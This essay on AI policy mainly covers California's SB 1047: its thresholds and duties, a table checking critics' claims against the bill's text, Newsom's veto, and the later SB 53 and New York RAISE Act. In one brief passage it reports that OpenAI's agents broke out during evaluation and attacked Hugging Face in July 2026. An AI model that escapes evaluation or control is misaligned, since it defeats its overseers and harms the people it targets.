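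Some advocates of fast AI development welcome pacing because they think it could save time. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) has the subtitle "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI," adapted from a military saying that careful movement saves time. The history of nuclear power gives this idea some support. The accident at Three Mile Island released little radiation, but afterward regulators stopped issuing licenses for months and imposed costly new requirements. An AI industry that avoided such an accident might progress faster over twenty years than one that rushed into it.

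In November Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, wrote that nobody had worked out what pacing meant or how to enforce it. He expected governments to try it anyway, and to choose a bad version if nobody designed a better one. Smith had come to doubt that pacing was the right subject. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reviews the evidence on whether AI will soon improve itself explosively and questions whether the safety debate should be organized around that event. Smith's main policy suggestions, securing biology laboratories and policing the modification of viruses, don't depend on whether it happens. Neither requires an agency to approve AI models, so the public-choice objections apply to them much less.

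Amodei had become more specific by December. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, reports that he proposed a legal speed limit on AI systems that build their successors, and that Anthropic was already following a 14-day version. Democrats were about to take control of both houses of Congress, which made new rules more likely. Opponents could still accuse Anthropic of protecting its lead, because a company that already obeys a limit gives up little when the law extends it to competitors.

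## The quarrel over California's SB 1047

Two years before Dario Amodei asked for limits on the pace of AI, people in and around the progress movement had to decide whether to accept a California law meant to prevent AI catastrophes. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. The Assembly passed the final version 48 to 16 and the Senate passed it 30 to 9, according to Bustamante's summary for the European Audiovisual Observatory. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The lobbying was so heavy that he said the bill "had created its own weather system," according to *California's AI Act Vetoed*.

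### What the final bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million worth of computing. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered one (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing over $10 million. GPT-4 would not have qualified. In *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape*, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, estimated that GPT-4's training used about a fifth of the computing threshold but expected the next generation of models to cross it.

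The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm." The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from an AI that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of similar gravity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

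Before training a covered model, a company had to protect it against theft and be able to shut it down. It also had to write and follow a safety protocol and publish a redacted copy. The protocol had to explain how the company would test for dangerous abilities and when it would shut the model down. The company could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026 it would have to hire an outside auditor every year. It had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours of learning of them. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to find out who was buying enough computing to train a covered model.

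A company could not punish employees for warning the attorney general or the labor commissioner about a dangerous model, even if the company had broken no law. The attorney general could sue a company that broke the rules. If the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For the cheapest covered model, the first penalty could be about $10 million. That is small compared with $500 million in damage, but the attorney general could also seek damages.

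The final bill would not have required anyone to get the state's permission to train or release a model. It therefore comes close to meeting the conditions Jason Crawford set out in his letters to Clara Collier that June, though his general principles do not amount to an endorsement of the bill.

### An ally on housing

The bill was awkward for progress writers because Wiener was one of their best allies on housing. Scott Alexander credits him with the law that lets California homeowners add a second small home to their property. Dean Ball began his first attack on the bill, *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, by noting that he and many others liked Wiener for his stance on housing. One of Ball's readers also admired Wiener's housing work, but called him "instinctively pro-regulation" despite what regulation had done to housing.

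Someone could consistently support Wiener on housing and oppose him on AI. His 2017 housing law, SB 35, took discretion away from local officials by making many cities approve projects that met objective standards. SB 1047 relied on "reasonable care," which a court would have had to judge afterward. But SB 1047 would not have required AI companies to get permits, which builders still need.

Ball kept attacking the bill through the summer. He wrote in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* that his first piece got attention mostly because Tyler Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, linked to it. In April Cowen posted an email from Ball there as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill* (2024), without adding his own opinion. The post doesn't show that Cowen agreed with Ball, but a reader of the *Guide to SB 1047* attributes to both men the warning that regulators look for new things to regulate.

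Adam Thierer also opposed the bill. The Pelican Institute's *The Meteoric Rise and Spectacular Fall of CA's SB1047* quotes him as saying it went wrong by "treating the very act of creating powerful computational systems as inherently risky." His own think tank welcomed the veto in *California Rejects AI Regulatory Extremism*.

The bill's best-known defenders among people in conversation with the movement were Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz explained the bill in the *Asterisk* article *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* Alexander recommended the article in *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* and concluded that SB 1047 was "actually a pretty good bill" that people had misrepresented.

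Alexander later gave the supporters' account in *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm opposed the bill. Elon Musk and his company xAI supported it, and Anthropic came to view it favorably after Wiener accepted many of its amendments. Alexander thought these positions refuted the critics who had called the bill a plot by big AI companies to shut out competitors. The positions are good evidence that the biggest companies did not want the bill, but a rule can burden newcomers more than established companies even if the established companies dislike it.

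A few weeks after the veto, Alexander went to a session on the bill at the 2024 Progress Conference. In *Notes From The Progress Studies Conference*, he reports that participants argued vehemently about how the California legislature works. The only point of agreement was respect for Wiener, "even among people whose careers centered around thwarting him."

### Checking the critics against the text

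Critics of the bill made claims about its wording, forecast its effects, and warned about the officials who would run it. Anyone can check the claims about wording, but they are hard to judge without knowing which version the critics meant, because legislators changed the bill a great deal.

As introduced, the bill also covered any model that could be expected to perform about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations, however little it cost to train. A company could avoid the strictest rules by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that it could "reasonably exclude" hazardous abilities in its model. A new Frontier Model Division would have charged AI companies fees to pay for its work. Legislators first replaced the performance test with the $100 million minimum training cost. On August 15, after Anthropic and others objected, Wiener removed the new division and the perjury penalty.

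| Claim | Who made it | How it compares with the text |
|---|---|---|
| The bill covered startups with small, efficient models | Ball, February 2024 | Right about the bill as introduced, but not after legislators added the $100 million minimum |
| A developer who was wrong about a model's safety would be guilty of a felony | Ball, February 2024 | Wrong, because perjury means knowingly making a false statement |
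| Using GPT-4 to write a phishing email to a water plant could count as a hazardous capability | Ball, April 2024 | Very unlikely, because the bill as introduced required $500 million in damage that would be much harder to cause without the model |
| The shutdown requirement would destroy open-source AI | The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, as Alexander reports | Wrong about the final bill, which required developers to shut down only the copies they controlled |
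| A model that gave precise instructions for a cyberattack would cause a critical harm | Ball, August 2024 | Wrong, because the attack also had to cause mass casualties or $500 million in damage |
| Following a good safety plan would not guarantee protection from liability | Ball, August 2024 | Right, because courts could treat the plan as relevant but "not conclusive" |
| Companies might have to share classified test results with California | Ball, August 2024 | Doubtful, because the bill gave way to federal law and to conflicting federal contracts |
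| The bill created a general-purpose regulator | R Street Institute, after the veto | Wrong, because the new board could deal only with thresholds, audits and guidance on critical harms |

Ball was closer to the truth about open models. The bill would have required developers to test what might happen after someone altered their models, including by removing the safeguards. This requirement is harder to meet for an open model, because its developer can't monitor or withdraw copies that other people hold. It was not a ban, but it would have made companies more cautious about releasing their most powerful models openly.

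Ball also complained that the bill's terms were unclear, and its definition of a modified model supports him. Read literally, the final bill made the original developer responsible for a lightly fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. A copy that a terrorist fine-tuned for a few thousand dollars would have fallen outside the definition. This was probably a drafting mistake, and other parts of the bill still required the developer to consider such changes before release, but a court might have had to decide which part prevailed.

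### Forecasts and distrust of officials

In June, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, asked whether the bill would mean the end of California's technology industry, according to The Nation (2024). Ball made a more careful version of this argument in *SB 1047 is Amended*. He imagined a 1984 law that held computer makers responsible for any major harm people did with their machines, and thought the industry would be much worse today as a result. The final bill was narrower, since a developer was liable only if it broke the rules. A company the size of Apple at its founding would also have been far below the thresholds. But the comparison shows why even a light duty worried him, since lawmakers might have extended it later.

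AI companies could not have escaped the bill by leaving California. Alexander learned at the conference session that any large state can impose rules on whatever companies sell there. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California apply its standards for raising pigs to pork from other states. This weakens the prediction that companies would leave, but supports the complaint that California would have been making national policy.

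Ball feared in 2024 that interest groups would put pressure on any new AI regulator. A reader of the *Guide to SB 1047* imagined Newsom seeing an insulting image on X and asking the attorney general to shut down Grok, xAI's chatbot. In this scenario, the attorney general replies that the bill deals only with catastrophes. The reader's fear had some basis, because a hostile official could have searched a company's paperwork for an unrelated violation and asked a court for an order against it. But federal officials found other ways to act against Anthropic in 2026, even without such a law.

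Ball also wanted stronger evidence before lawmakers acted. In his April email he called models that break the law on their own "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law." In August he conceded that if AI became as dangerous as the bill's supporters feared, the bill would be "among the lightest touch ways of mitigating foreseeable harms." He did not think AI was that dangerous yet and promised to change his mind if the evidence changed.

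The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the kind of event he had called science fiction, but it is unclear whether SB 1047 would have prevented it. The bill's ban on using a dangerous model exempted training and evaluation, and OpenAI's agents were being evaluated when they broke out. Its security and shutdown requirements might still have helped. The 72-hour rule would have applied only if the failure demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, and lawyers could have disputed whether it did.

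### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and said a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give people "a false sense of security," since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also said the bill ignored how people used a model and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

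Alexander doubted that anyone's real objection to the bill was that it regulated too few models. Its opponents had asked for guarantees that it would exempt small ones, and he thought Newsom had no plan for a stricter law. He blamed the influence of wealthy donors, including the investor Ron Conway, who apparently lobbied against the bill. Alexander did not show that their influence decided the outcome, and he admitted he did not fully understand why Conway opposed the bill.

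Newsom's point about small models still deserves an answer. Specialized biology models usually cost far less than $100 million to train, and the state agency that would have updated the computing threshold could not have lowered the minimum cost. Falling prices would also have exempted some models. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, a training run that cost $100 million in mid-2024 would cost about $50 million by early 2027, and the same model would be exempt although it would be no less dangerous. But Newsom's point is a reason to add rules for specialized models, and the veto left California without rules for either specialized or expensive models.

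His complaint about basic functions is weaker. The bill's duties fell on companies that trained covered models and on those that rented out large computing clusters. A hospital that used a covered model to schedule appointments would have had no duties. Alexander also explained why it made sense to regulate the developer. If Meta released a model and al-Qaeda adapted it for terrorism, a rule about the final use would work only if al-Qaeda obeyed California law.

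In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz summarized most of the bill's demands on companies as "have a policy at all, tell us what it is and then follow it." His summary leaves out the audits and liability, which made the bill more than a disclosure law.

### SB 53 and the state laws that followed

After the veto, some supporters warned that the AI industry had rejected the mildest law it would ever get, and that critics of technology would write the next one. Ball urged them to seek a compromise instead. In a passage Alexander quotes, Ball suggested splitting up SB 1047 and working on audits, whistleblower protection and transparency separately.

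Wiener's next bill on catastrophic risk, SB 53, was milder. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. A company counts as a large developer only if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earns over $500 million a year. The law doesn't require audits or the ability to shut models down, and it creates no new liability for catastrophic harm. Fines are at most $1 million per violation. On a Lawfare podcast about the new law, a host introduced Wiener by praising his work on housing and transit.

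New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it closer to SB 53. The RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, the same deadline as in SB 1047.

SB 53 included two of the three pieces Ball had suggested, leaving out the audits. By April 2026 he was calling for national transparency rules, so he had come to accept much of what the narrower laws do. He would still prefer that the federal government write such rules, and had argued in 2024 that auditing AI companies and judging weapons risks were federal jobs. Thierer's objection is harder to satisfy, because SB 53 drops the audits and the liability but still singles out companies for building powerful models, whatever people do with them.

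The forecasts about SB 1047 were mainly about liability and open models, so experience with SB 53 cannot settle most of them. The audits may still return, since the draft bill in Congress in June 2026 included them. That bill would also have temporarily blocked state laws, giving critics of California's role much of what they wanted.
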